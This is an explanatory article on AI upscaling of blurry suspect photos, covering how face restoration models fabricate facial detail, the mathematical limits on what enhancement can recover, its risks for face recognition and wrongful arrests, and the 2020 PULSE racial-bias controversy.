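# AI upscaling of blurry suspect photos and the facial detail it fabricates

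## What happens when a blurry photo is enlarged or sharpened

AI upscaling uses trained software to turn a small or blurred picture into a larger, sharper one. Police officers and members of the public have applied it to photos of suspects, usually stills from surveillance video, hoping someone will recognise the face. In September 2025 the FBI released blurry pictures of the man it sought for the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk, and people ran them through the chatbots Grok and ChatGPT, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation* (2025). The results looked clearer, but details had changed. PolitiFact found that Grok had distorted the man's sunglasses and replaced a flag design, which appeared to include an eagle, with a white patch of random shapes.

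A flag design is easy to compare with the original photo, but the face is harder to check because the original hardly shows it. A face 20 pixels wide and 24 high has 480 pixels, while a portrait 1,024 pixels square has 1,048,576. If the face fills the portrait, the software has supplied more than two thousand pixels for every one the camera recorded. Some of the detail in those pixels follows from the original 480. The rest is *fabricated detail*, which the input does not determine and which the software supplied from what it had learned from other pictures.

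### Why the face is so small to begin with

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each holding one number for brightness (usually from 0 for black to 255 for white) or three numbers for colour. Resolution is loosely the number of pixels in the picture, but the number covering the face matters more for recognising someone. When the person moves or the lens is out of focus, the picture blurs because light from each point of the face lands on several pixels, and each pixel records a mixture of points. Dim light adds noise, which is random variation in the pixel values. The recorder then compresses the video, storing an approximation that takes less space, and fine skin texture is among the first details lost. *Does Size Matter?*, on the CM Law Library Blog, points out that converting the file to another format can lower the quality again.

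An 8-megapixel camera records a frame about 3,840 pixels wide. If it covers a forecourt 20 metres across, each metre gets 192 pixels. A face gets about 31, using the average width of 16 cm given in the camera maker Axis's *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025). Under IEC 62676-4, the international standard for planning video surveillance, 20 pixels across the face are enough to perceive a person but no distinguishing characteristics, 80 are needed to verify somebody already known, and 240 to establish an identity with high certainty. To reach 240, the same camera could cover a strip only 2.56 metres wide. Axis warns that light, optics and compression can make these figures too optimistic or too strict.

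The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4 set a lower requirement than the 2025 revision, stating that 250 pixels per metre, or 40 across the face, allowed identification "beyond reasonable doubt". Michael Meissner, who led the revision, writes in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025) that leading police image experts consider that degree of certainty impossible. He gives 80 pixels across the face as sufficient for most face recognition software. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites a stricter figure from a US forensic standards body, 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. Adult pupils are about 6.3 cm apart, so 64 pixels between them means roughly 160 across the face, twice Meissner's figure. The resolution needed varies with the software.

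Much real footage meets neither figure. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) introduced QMUL-SurvFace, a collection of 463,507 surveillance images of 15,573 people, in which the average face is 24 pixels high and 20 wide. The images come from footage meant for tracking people's whole bodies from camera to camera, so the faces are probably smaller than those filmed over a shop counter. A better camera helps but doesn't guarantee a clear face. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) filmed people indoors with an 8-megapixel dome camera for *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*, and still got faces that were blurred by movement, turned away, bent downwards, or half hidden by caps and doors. In some frames, their face detection software marked hands and toes as faces.

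### What "enhancement" can mean

People describe at least five different operations as enlarging or sharpening a photo, and it is useful to know where each one gets its new pixel values.

Adjusting brightness or contrast is the mildest kind of enhancement. The software applies one rule to the whole picture, so each pixel's new value depends only on its old one. If the pixels in a dark face have values between 40 and 80, the software can stretch that range to 0–255, so that differences too faint to notice become visible. Pixels that the camera recorded as equal stay equal. Forensic laboratories have long accepted this general kind of work, provided the examiner preserves the original. *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* dates forensic image enhancement to the 1840s.

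Interpolation adds pixels. Take two neighbours with values of 40 and 80 and put a new pixel midway between them. The simplest averaging formula gives it

(40 + 80) / 2 = 60.

With three new pixels in the gap, the row becomes 40, 50, 60, 70, 80. The picture now has more pixels but no information from outside the photo. If a small dark mole lay between the two recorded points and the true value there was 20, the formula would still give 60, as it would for any face with the same two recorded values.

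*Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes guidance for forensic practitioners, describes three common methods that differ in how many neighbouring pixels they use. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one adjacent pixel, bilinear averages four, and bicubic averages sixteen, with different weights for each pixel. Copying leaves jagged blocks, while averaging can blur edges or put a faint halo around them. At tenfold enlargement, a single recorded pixel may spread across a hundred. But the same input and formula always give the same output, so another examiner can repeat the work. SWGDE advises caution with machine-learning methods of resizing because their results are difficult to repeat.

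With video, software can combine several frames of the same person, so the new pixel values come from other recordings of the same face. The software aligns the frames and averages them. Random noise differs from frame to frame and partly cancels; if the noise is independent, averaging 16 frames cuts it to a quarter. Combining frames can also recover real detail. When the head shifts by half a pixel, the next frame samples points that fell between the pixels of the last one, so a detail such as a mole may appear even if one frame missed it. This is the older form of *super-resolution*, the name for upscaling that tries to recover finer detail than the input shows. SWGIT's *Best Practices for Video Forensic Analysis* (2009) already listed frame averaging as an accepted activity. The method depends on good alignment, which is harder to achieve when faces turn and change expression. Amped Software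 (2023), which sells a program for this work, warns users that an alignment setting meant for flat surfaces should not be applied to faces.

Face restoration is super-resolution and deblurring by a model trained specifically on faces. Developers usually train the model by taking sharp portraits, degrading them with blur, noise and compression, and adjusting the model until its output resembles the sharp versions. The model thereby learns a *prior*, a set of expectations about which faces are likely, before it receives the suspect's photo. Its output combines this prior with information from the photo. Where the mole was, it may return a pixel value of 60 or 20, or the edge of a wrinkle, depending on the surrounding pixels and the faces in the training set. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* calls what such tools can add "artificial pixel information"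 and uses the restoration model GFP-GAN as its example. Das and colleagues describe another model, CodeFormer, which has an adjustable setting that trades visual sharpness against preserving the person's identity. Changing that setting can therefore produce several different portraits from one blurred photo.

The general image models in ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok depart further from the original photo. They use the uploaded photo and a written request as guidance to generate a whole new picture, which may keep none of the original pixels and can change the clothes and background as much as the face. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) examined an AI-enhanced video frame from a fatal shooting by immigration agents in January 2026. It found that an agent's head and hands had disappeared and a boot had become something like a jagged rock. Errors in faces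 can be harder to notice. Gizmodo traced a rumour that Donald Trump had suffered a stroke to an "enhanced" press photo with a lump on his forehead. That image can be checked against thousands of good photographs of Trump, but there may be none of an unidentified suspect.

Sometimes a mask or scarf covers part of the face. Filling in a covered or missing region with generated content is called *inpainting*. The model has only the visible part of the picture and its prior to work from. The recorded pixels rule out very few possible mouths when the mouth is covered, fewer than when it is only blurred. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that social media users had used Grok to do this to an image of a masked immigration agent after another Minneapolis shooting that month.

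### From the camera to the courtroom

A suspect photo can be used for several purposes in turn, and someone can enhance it before any of them. Police may publish it for tips, hoping a friend or colleague will recognize the face. The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered picture to seek tips after a break-in at a speedway and then withdrew it, according to Public Radio East's *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* (2026).

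Police may also search the photo in a face recognition system. Merino and colleagues reconstruct the procedure from the court papers in Williams v. City of Detroit, the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face recognition match. A surveillance camera filmed a theft, and the video yielded three stills of the thief. The photo that police submit to a search is the *probe image*. This one was rated "poor" but was still searched against about 49 million driving licence, identity card and arrest photos. Two recognition programs each returned a *candidate list*, a ranked set of the 243 most similar known faces. An expired licence photo of Robert Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current licence photo was in the same database but on neither list. An analyst then picked Williams from the list as the investigative lead. Merino and colleagues mention no AI upscaling in the case,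 which suggests that a poor probe image can lead to a wrongful arrest without it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years.

A human examiner is supposed to catch the software's mistakes by comparing the face in the probe image with each candidate's, feature by feature. If the probe image contains fabricated detail, the search has already selected candidates who resemble that detail, and an examiner who compares them with the same altered image will find the same resemblance. At trial, jurors may look at the footage themselves, and some enlargement is hard to avoid because televisions and monitors interpolate pictures to fit the screen with no notice to the viewer.

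To search for a face, a recognition program converts each face into a list of values, often 512 of them, and calculates a *similarity score* for two faces from their lists. One common score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated faces. Some programs instead report a distance *d*, which is smaller for faces that are more alike. If the lists are scaled to length one, *d*² = 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is the cosine score. The operator sets a *threshold* and treats two faces that score above it as the same person. A *false match* occurs when photos of two different people score above the threshold, and a *non-match* occurs when two photos of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases non-matches.

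*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) measures how often AI-reconstructed faces fail to match the right person. With the recognition program ArcFace, ordinary photos of the same person had an average similarity score of 0.71 and photos of different people 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in both groups. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of about 0.23 allows one false match in 100 comparisons, and about 0.42 allows one in a million. Ordinary photos of the same person almost always score above even the higher threshold. Cooper and Farid then had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the medical masks from photos of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. At the lower threshold 8.1% of the results failed to match, and at the higher threshold 52.3% did. They also put one senator's photo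 through ChatGPT 100 times and got scores from 0.29 to 0.54, so at the higher threshold the same request could produce a match or a non-match by chance. They set the thresholds using pairs of real faces and did not measure how often a reconstructed face matches a stranger.

If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of the Michigan database's 49 million photos would turn up about 49 wrong people. Low resolution causes the opposite error, a failure to match photos of the same person, which is a serious practical reason to try enhancement. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) describes a test on 43 people filmed by surveillance cameras. At close range, the best program missed no matches. At long range, where faces were about 20 pixels high, the two best programs failed to match about 65% of the time.

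Tests with recognition software can show whether enhancement helps or harms such a search, by running thousands of faces of known identity with and without it. Tests with human viewers can show whether a sharper picture makes people more accurate or only more confident. How much a blurred photo determines is a mathematical question that neither kind of test can settle. The public demonstration of the upscaling program PULSE in 2020 bears on the narrower question of which faces a model tends to produce when many would fit. Reports from manhunts and police departments describe what people did with the pictures under pressure, but they overrepresent failures that came to light. Court records give judges' reasons for admitting or excluding a picture, though a judge can exclude an accurate one.

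## Why one blurry photo fits many faces, and how generative models choose among them

Researchers who build face restoration software usually start from a short equation for how a sharp face becomes a poor picture. Kauser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *SwinIFS*, use its simplest form. With shorter symbols it reads

*y* = ↓ₛ(*x* ∗ *k*) + *n*

Here *x* is the sharp picture a perfect camera would have recorded, and *y* is the photo investigators have. The blur kernel *k* is a small grid of weights that describes how far the light from one point spreads over its neighbours. The star stands for convolution, which applies those weights at every position, so that each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings. The arrow ↓ₛ stands for downsampling by a factor *s*, which leaves one pixel for each block *s* pixels wide and *s* high. The last term, *n*, is noise. Real footage is usually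 also compressed.

To restore the photo, software has to work backwards from *y* to *x*. With surveillance footage, nobody knows *k* or *n* exactly either, and researchers call this harder version *blind* restoration. For example, a soft line beside the mouth may be a faint crease in good focus or a deep one in bad focus.

### Counting the pictures that fit

Even without blur and noise, nobody can reverse the equation. Suppose the camera averages each block of four pixels into one, and records exactly 100. The four original values must then add up to 400. An 8-bit pixel can take any whole value from 0 to 255, so four pixels can reach that total in 8,752,741 ways. These include a flat patch, with all four pixels at 100, and a hard edge, with two pixels at 200 and two at 0.

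The recorded value still rules out most possibilities. Four 8-bit pixels can take about 4.3 billion combinations, and a recorded average of 100 eliminates 99.8% of them. But the number of unknowns grows quickly with magnification. Enlarging an image from 16×16 pixels to 1024×1024 leaves only one equation for each block of 4,096 unknown pixel values.

In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them*, Baker and Kanade (2000) showed that those equations provide far less useful information as magnification increases. Software of the time filled the gap by assuming that neighbouring pixels probably have similar values. Baker and Kanade found that at high enough magnification, any such smoothness assumption makes the picture too smooth. They proposed recognising local features in the small picture, such as part of an eye, and sharpening each one using a collection of small and large training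 pictures. In the 2002 journal version they called this a "hallucination" algorithm, and the field still uses that word for detail of this kind.

They meant it as a description, not a criticism. On frontal faces and printed Roman text, their algorithm beat existing methods in both appearance and pixel error. Detail from a prior can therefore bring a picture closer to the truth on average. But frontal faces suit the method well, because the eyes and mouth are always roughly where they are in the training pictures.

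### How a prior narrows the choice

Nearly all the combinations in these counts look like random speckle. A prior removes them, and Bayes' rule describes how:

P(*x* | *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*)

P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a face *x*, once blurred and shrunk, would give the photo *y*. P(*x*) is the prior probability of that face. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the *posterior*, P(*x* | *y*), which is the probability of each face given the photo. With a sharp photo, P(*y* | *x*) is close to zero for almost every face but the right one, so the prior hardly matters. With a 20-pixel face, P(*y* | *x*) is nearly equal for many faces, so their ranking depends mostly on the prior.

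Many faces remain possible after this step, but the software has to output a single picture. In the interpolation example, a mole fell between recorded pixels of 40 and 80. Suppose that of 100 people whose faces fit those readings, 95 have plain skin at the missing point, with a true value of 60, and 5 have a mole, with a true value of 20.

| What the software returns | Pixel value | Mean squared error | What happens to moles |
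|---|---|---|---|
| The average, weighted by probability | 58 | 76 | Every face gets a trace too faint to notice |
| The likeliest value | 60 | 80 | All of them disappear |
| A random draw, weighted by probability | 60 or 20 | 152 | About 5 faces in 100 get one, mostly people without a mole |

The average, 58, has the smallest error, but none of the 100 people has that value. Averaging all the possible values across a whole portrait produces a blur. Blau and Michaeli (2017) demonstrated this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* with pictures made up of 100 small handwritten digits, some replaced with blank tiles. They added noise and then tried to remove it. Averaging produced blurry digits. Choosing the most likely picture produced sharp ones, but as the noise increased it produced more and more blank tiles, because the blank was the most common single picture in the collection. Similarly,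 software that always returns the most likely face will tend to remove scars, moles and crooked teeth, which are the features a witness might recognise.

### Sharpness and accuracy

Blau and Michaeli went on to prove that the conflict doesn't depend on the method. They define *distortion* as the average difference between the restored picture and the true one, by any measure of difference. They define *perceptual quality* by how hard it is to tell restored pictures from real photographs. The best possible judge, shown one picture and asked whether it is real, succeeds with probability

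½ + ½ *d*,

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two collections of pictures. It is 0 if restored pictures have exactly the same statistics as real ones, and the judge can then do no better than toss a coin. Blau and Michaeli prove that whenever the photo does not fully determine the original, there is a limit to how well software can do on both counts at once. At that limit, a more realistic picture must be a less accurate one. They also point out that software could achieve perfect realism by ignoring the photo and returning random photographs of other things. A portrait that looks real is therefore no evidence that it is right.

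The theorem has less force than it may seem to have. It concerns averages over many pictures, and it applies only to software already at the limit. A crude program can become both sharper and more accurate, and a new restoration model may well beat an old one on both. The price of realism also has a ceiling. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula, due to Freirich and colleagues, for the case where distortion is squared error:

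D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

D\* is the error of the average picture, P\* is the distance between such averages and real pictures, and P is the largest distance from real pictures that we are willing to accept. In the mole example, D\* and P\*² are both 76, so requiring complete realism (P = 0) gives an error of 152, the same as the random draw in the table. P\*² cannot exceed D\*, so complete realism at most doubles the smallest possible squared error.

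Real programs show the same trade-off between accuracy and realism. *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared several on faces shrunk to a quarter of their width. It reported pixel accuracy in decibels, where a drop of 3 decibels means roughly twice the squared error. It measured realism with a score called FID, where lower is better. RCAN, an upscaling model, reached 27.2 decibels and an FID of 94. ESRGAN, which its developers trained to produce realistic texture, reached only 23.7 decibels but an FID of 49. Bicubic interpolation, a simple way to enlarge an image, reached 25.4 decibels, so ESRGAN's sharper faces matched the original pixels less closely than simple enlargements did.

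### GFP-GAN

Wang and colleagues' own model, GFP-GAN, was the main subject of that comparison. They trained it on 70,000 sharp portraits, each 512 pixels square. They made a degraded copy of each portrait using the equation above plus JPEG compression, with random amounts of blur, shrinkage, noise and compression. They shrank the copies by a factor of up to eight, to a minimum width of 64 pixels, so a surveillance face 20 pixels wide is well outside the training range.

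GFP-GAN first passes a photo through a network called a U-Net, which shrinks it in seven stages and enlarges it again in seven, removing as much of the blur and noise as it can. The U-Net produces a compact summary of the face and maps of where edges and shapes lie at several resolutions. Further layers convert the summary into a code for StyleGAN2, a generative model already trained to produce realistic portraits of people who do not exist. StyleGAN2 uses this code to compute the internal features of a face close to the one in the photo, including eyelashes, teeth and skin texture that the photo may not show.

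That face would usually show the wrong person, so GFP-GAN corrects it with the maps from the U-Net. At each resolution, it divides StyleGAN2's features into two parts and leaves one unchanged to keep the face realistic. It multiplies the other by α and adds β, both calculated from the photo for each position, which pulls the eyes, nose and mouth towards those in the photo. The final portrait therefore mixes evidence and prior in every region, and nobody can identify particular pixels as the recorded ones.

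Wang and colleagues tested the correction by removing it. They measured identity as the angle between ArcFace's lists for the restored face and the true one. The angle was 47.9 degrees for the blurred photos, 34.6 for the full GFP-GAN, and 74.8 without the correction, so StyleGAN2's uncorrected faces resembled the right person less than the blurred photos did. Applying the correction to all the features lowered the angle slightly further, to 34.4 degrees, but made the faces less realistic, so the researchers kept the version that corrects only some of them.

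The gain from 47.9 to 34.6 degrees needs some caution because ArcFace, the program used to measure it, also helped train GFP-GAN. One of the training penalties was the distance ArcFace measured between restored and true faces. By pixel accuracy, GFP-GAN's output (25.1 decibels) was slightly worse than the blurred photo it started from (25.4). Wang and colleagues answer that pixel measures agree poorly with human judgement. They also report that severe degradation produces twisted detail, that faces turned far from the camera look unnatural, and that a grey photo may come back with the wrong skin colour. The colour problem could affect suspect photos, since many security cameras record in grey at night.

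### CodeFormer and its fidelity setting

In *Towards Robust Blind Face Restoration with Codebook Lookup Transformer*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2022) write that a degraded face has infinitely many plausible sharp versions. Their model, CodeFormer, narrows the choice by building every face from a fixed stock of parts. They first trained a network to compress a sharp portrait into a grid of 16×16 cells and replace each cell's contents with the nearest of 1,024 learned items, which make up the *codebook*. A second network, the decoder, turns the grid back into a portrait 512 pixels square. Choosing one of 1,024 items takes 10 bits, so the grid's 256 cells need 2,560 bits, or 320 bytes. An uncompressed 512-pixel-square colour picture takes 786,432 bytes. Everything in the portrait beyond those 320 bytes comes from what the codebook and decoder learned from other people's faces.

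Blurring a photo changes the contents of each cell, so the nearest item is often the wrong one. CodeFormer therefore uses a Transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to process all 256 cells together and calculate how probable each of the 1,024 items is for each cell. A dark smear beside one eye and another on the bridge of the nose may together suggest glasses, though neither would alone. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, matching each cell separately lost a pair of glasses that the Transformer recovered.

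The adjustable setting, *w*, runs from 0 to 1. It controls how strongly the photo corrects the decoder's features *F* after CodeFormer has selected the items:

*F*′ = *F* + *w* × (α*F* + β)

As in GFP-GAN, the model calculates α and β partly from the photo. At *w* = 0, the photo affects only which items are selected, and the decoder builds the face from those items. At *w* = 1, the correction applies in full and brings in some of the photo's blur and noise. The default is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues say the setting trades quality against fidelity, but fidelity here means closeness to the photo, which isn't the same as closeness to the person when the photo is very poor. In their tests, raising *w* from 0 to 1 increased the average ArcFace score against the true face only from 0.58 to 0.60.

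Another of their results shows that most of the error remaining in CodeFormer's output comes from selecting the wrong codebook items. The blurred photos scored 0.32 and CodeFormer's output 0.60, but the score rose to 0.89 when the researchers gave the decoder the correct items, taken from the sharp original. The codebook can therefore represent most faces fairly well. Selection is the step that depends on what the photo shows. The model does worst on faces in profile, which are scarce in its training set and common in surveillance video.

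### Diffusion models, and why repeated runs differ

Many newer restoration programs use diffusion. In training, the software adds random noise to a sharp portrait *x*₀, in growing amounts:

*x*ₜ = *x*₀ + σₜ*z*

Here *z* is a picture of random noise and σₜ sets its strength at step *t*. By the last step the portrait is no longer visible. A network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and a blurred copy of the same portrait. To restore a suspect's photo, the software starts from a new picture of pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each step, using the photo as a guide. Each step moves the picture towards faces that are more probable given that photo, until the noise has become a portrait.

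The result is close to the random draw in the mole table. Different starting noise produces a different face, and some programs add more noise along the way. In *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026) state that their model can produce several slightly different solutions, all consistent with one photo. They generate two and average them. For two independent draws in the mole example, averaging would cut the mean squared error from 152 to 114. But when one draw has the mole and the other doesn't, the average is a grey smudge with a value of 40.

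Chatbots that edit pictures make random choices as they generate an image, which would explain why Cooper and Farid got such different similarity scores from 100 identical requests. A program that always picks the most likely option would return the same face every time, but that face could still be wrong.

Running a model repeatedly and marking where the portraits differ gives a rough map of what the photo left open. CodeFormer doesn't need repeated runs because it calculates how probable each codebook item is in each cell of its grid, although the finished portrait shows a doubtful eyelid as sharply as a certain one. Such a map can only reflect the model's own prior, however. If no training face had a mole in a particular spot, every run would produce plain skin there, and the map would mark that spot as certain.

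### Why a general editor changes the clothes too

Dedicated face restorers limit the damage by working on only part of the picture. In Norman and Farid's *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), CodeFormer received only the face, cropped and aligned to a standard position, while a separate model upscaled the background. A general image editor usually works from numerical features of the whole photo and the request, so a logo or the pattern of a tie survives only if those features describe it precisely enough. The wording of the request also matters, because asking for a "clear, professional" portrait may pull the result towards training pictures captioned with those words, which tend to have tidy collars and plain backgrounds.

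This process doesn't ensure that the new picture would turn back into the original photo if someone blurred and shrank it again. A simple check is to shrink the enhanced picture to the size of the original and compare the two. If they clearly differ, the software has changed something that the camera recorded, as Grok apparently did with the flag design in the Kirk picture. A match shows only that the enhanced face is one of the many that fit the original photo. PULSE, the program behind the controversy of 2020, searches for faces that pass this test.

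### How much of the detail is wrong

In *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) shrank sharp photos of celebrities by a factor of 16, restored them with several programs, and used the face analysis software DeepFace to compare each result with the original. DeepFace accepted CodeFormer's output as the same person in 50.3% of cases. It gave both pictures the same gender label in 95.2% of cases but the same race label in only 64.8%, and its age estimates differed by 4.6 years on average. For two diffusion models, DifFace and PGDiff, DeepFace accepted the output as the same person in 73.0% and 32.9% of cases respectively.

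Some of those changed labels are probably DeepFace's mistakes, since automatic race labels can be unreliable even on good photos. Yang and colleagues also don't give figures for the blurred photos before restoration, so the test can't show whether restoring them helped. It does show that fabricated detail goes well beyond skin texture. In one example, CodeFormer turned a blurred tattoo into a dark patch.

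Their own program reached 89.6% on identity and 96.6% on the race label, but it also learned from other photos of the same person, about five of which were enough. It blanks out the face in the blurred photo and uses what it learned to generate a new one. This may be useful for repairing a family album, but the police have no such photos of an unknown suspect, and using photos of somebody they already suspect would be dangerous. When Yang and colleagues fitted the program to one person and then gave it a blurred photo of another, the output kept the background of the blurred photo but took on facial features of the first person. A detective who did this could get a sharp picture of the suspect no matter whom the camera had filmed.

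### The limit on what processing can add

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, applies to every one of these methods. Let W be the identity of the person in front of the camera, Y the blurred photo and Z the enhanced picture. If the software makes Z from Y, without any other evidence about who was there, then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; Y)

The mutual information I(W; Y) between the person W and the photo Y is the amount, in bits, by which the photo reduces our uncertainty about the person. Anyone who has the photo learns nothing further about the person from the enhanced picture, so the two pictures together carry exactly as much information about the person as the photo alone. The enhanced picture can't carry more information than the two together, so it can't carry more than the photo.

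Suppose 1,024 men are equally likely to have committed a robbery, which is an uncertainty of 10 bits. If the blurred photo fits 64 of them equally well, it supplies 4 bits of information and leaves 6 bits of uncertainty. An enhanced picture may look exactly like one of the 64, but the other 63 are as likely as they were before the enhancement.

A model trained on 70,000 portraits does bring in outside information, but only about faces in general. That information helps in reading the photo, but the inequality holds even for a perfect reader who knows everything about faces. Neither the training portraits nor the random starting noise depends on who committed the robbery. Photos of a suspect don't help either, because they show what he looks like, not whether he was there.

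But the argument assumes a perfect reader, and police officers and recognition programs fall well short of one. A program may misplace the eyes in a tiny picture, or its developers may have trained it only on large, sharp ones. It might then pick the right man once in 200 attempts, when a perfect reader could do so once in 64 from the same photo. Enhancement could close some of that gap without adding any information.

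*Does Deep Learning-Based Super-Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (Velan, Fontani and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments, published by Fookes and colleagues in 2012, in which the simplest kind of enlargement, bilinear interpolation, significantly improved automatic face recognition. This was mainly because the programs could align the enlarged faces more easily. Interpolation uses only the recorded pixels, so the whole improvement came from using them better. The experiments also included one method that had learned from other faces, based on Baker and Kanade's hallucination algorithm, and it always did worse than interpolation. Today's models are far better, but the results remain mixed. Norman and Farid, for instance, found gains only when they applied restoration selectively.

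A picture can help a recognition program without looking good. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) extended Blau and Michaeli's proof by adding the error rate of a program that sorts the restored pictures into classes. They proved that software can't minimise distortion, unnatural appearance and classification error all at once. This holds for a given classification program and for the best possible one. Developers who want to help a face search would therefore do better to aim for that directly than for attractive portraits.

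Each additional frame of the same person is a new measurement, so several frames together can contain much more information than any single one. The inequality then applies to the whole set of frames. For their diffusion model, Dos Santos and colleagues compute a list of 512 values for the face in each low-quality frame and combine the lists, mostly by averaging. The combined list then guides the restoration of one chosen frame. All the frames must show the same person, which is easy to ensure within one continuous shot and harder across several cameras.

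In the book chapter *Super-Resolution* (2001), Baker and Kanade showed that under a smoothness assumption, high magnification gives pictures with very little fine detail no matter how many frames are used, even without noise. In *Super-Resolution with Structured Motion* (2025), Litterio, Lizarazo-Ferro and colleagues argue that much larger gains are possible with a different kind of prior and very precise knowledge of how the camera or the object moved. They even use motion blur, which most methods treat as a nuisance. A laboratory can control motion that precisely, but for a man who turns his head as he walks past a shop counter, the software would have to estimate the motion from the same blurred frames.

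## The PULSE controversy of 2020

PULSE, short for Photo Upsampling via Latent Space Exploration, is a program that turns very small pictures of faces into large, sharp portraits. Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University introduced it in *PULSE* (2020). In June 2020, it turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man, and researchers argued for weeks about the cause.

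### How the search works

PULSE doesn't sharpen the photo. It looks for an imaginary person who would have produced the same photo. The imaginary people come from StyleGAN, the predecessor of the model inside GFP-GAN, which the chip maker Nvidia had trained on 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr. StyleGAN turns a list of 512 random numbers, *z*, into a portrait *G*(*z*) that is 1,024 pixels square. PULSE searches for a list whose portrait matches the blurred photo *y* once it has been shrunk to the same size. It measures the mismatch with a *downscaling loss*:

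L(*z*) = Σ |↓*G*(*z*) − *y*|ᵖ

The arrow stands for shrinking, and the sum runs over the pixels of the small picture. With *p* = 2, the loss is the sum of the squared differences. In the most extreme setting, the photo is 16×16 pixels. PULSE starts from a random list of numbers, calculates which small changes to them would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It does this 100 times, which takes about five seconds on one graphics processor. A portrait counts as a match if the loss is 0.001 or less.

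The search also needs a rule to keep it among realistic faces. StyleGAN normally draws the 512 numbers in each list from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their squares add up to roughly 512, so the list, treated as a vector, nearly always has a length close to √512, or about 22.6. Earlier researchers had discouraged unlikely lists with a penalty, but it pulled every list towards zero, where hardly any training lists lay. Menon and colleagues instead kept the search on the surface of a sphere with a radius of √512.

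With that rule alone, PULSE often couldn't match the photo. StyleGAN feeds a processed version of the list, copied 18 times, into the 18 layers that build up the portrait. Menon and colleagues let the 18 copies differ from one another, with a penalty that grows with the angle θ between each pair:

Σ θ(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)², summed over all pairs

PULSE can therefore reach somewhat more faces than StyleGAN would normally produce. When the researchers loosened the rules further, they mostly got distorted faces or pictures that weren't faces.

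### What the developers claimed

Menon and colleagues claimed that PULSE produced more realistic faces, at higher magnification, than any earlier method, and that these faces matched the input when shrunk. They did not claim to recover the original person. One of their illustrations showed several clearly different faces that all shrank to the same small picture.

For the PULSE paper, 40 people rated the quality of real face photos and of faces enlarged from 16×16 to 128×128 pixels, on a scale of 1 to 5. PULSE scored 3.60, close to the 3.74 for the real photos and well above the 2.92 for the best rival, FSRGAN. At 1024×1024, the invented faces looked more natural than the real ones by an automatic measure called NIQE, where lower is better. By this measure, PULSE scored 2.47 and the real photos 3.90.

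PULSE had much worse pixel accuracy than bicubic interpolation, a simple way to enlarge an image. It scored 22.0 decibels against 23.4, which means nearly 40% more squared error. Menon and colleagues reported this in an appendix and said they weren't aiming for pixel accuracy, which is reasonable given their goal. But they didn't test whether a person or a recognition program could still identify anyone from the results.

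### June 2020

On 19 June the programmer Denis Malimonov posted Face Depixelizer, an online demo that let anyone run PULSE. The next day a Twitter user called Chicken3gg posted the Obama picture. The original showed a man with dark skin, black hair and brown eyes, and the face in the output had white skin, brown hair and blue eyes, according to The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020).

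Robert Ness, a machine learning engineer, ran the code on his own computer, which ruled out a hoax or a fault in the demo. PULSE made him look white, and did the same to the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Vice reported the same result for the actress Lucy Liu. Sachit Menon, who is Indian, told The Register that PULSE sometimes worked on his photo but often made him white. The developers then wrote on the project's GitHub page that PULSE appeared to produce white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color", as quoted in The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

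A face can change colour and still match the photo because a pixel's colour depends on the lighting as well as the skin. A pale face in dim light can shrink to the same pixels as a darker face in bright light. The first public code also had a fault. If the search ended without a match, the program returned its last attempt instead of reporting that it had found nothing. Some of the portraits people shared may therefore have failed PULSE's own test for a match.

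### The revised paper

Menon and colleagues didn't mention bias in the abstract they published in the conference proceedings. They later added a section on bias and a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. They considered four possible causes of the bias.

The sphere might have excluded people of colour if StyleGAN placed their faces at unusual distances from the centre, but changing the sphere's radius made no apparent difference. The search might also have missed suitable faces. Running it from many more random starting points didn't seem to help either.

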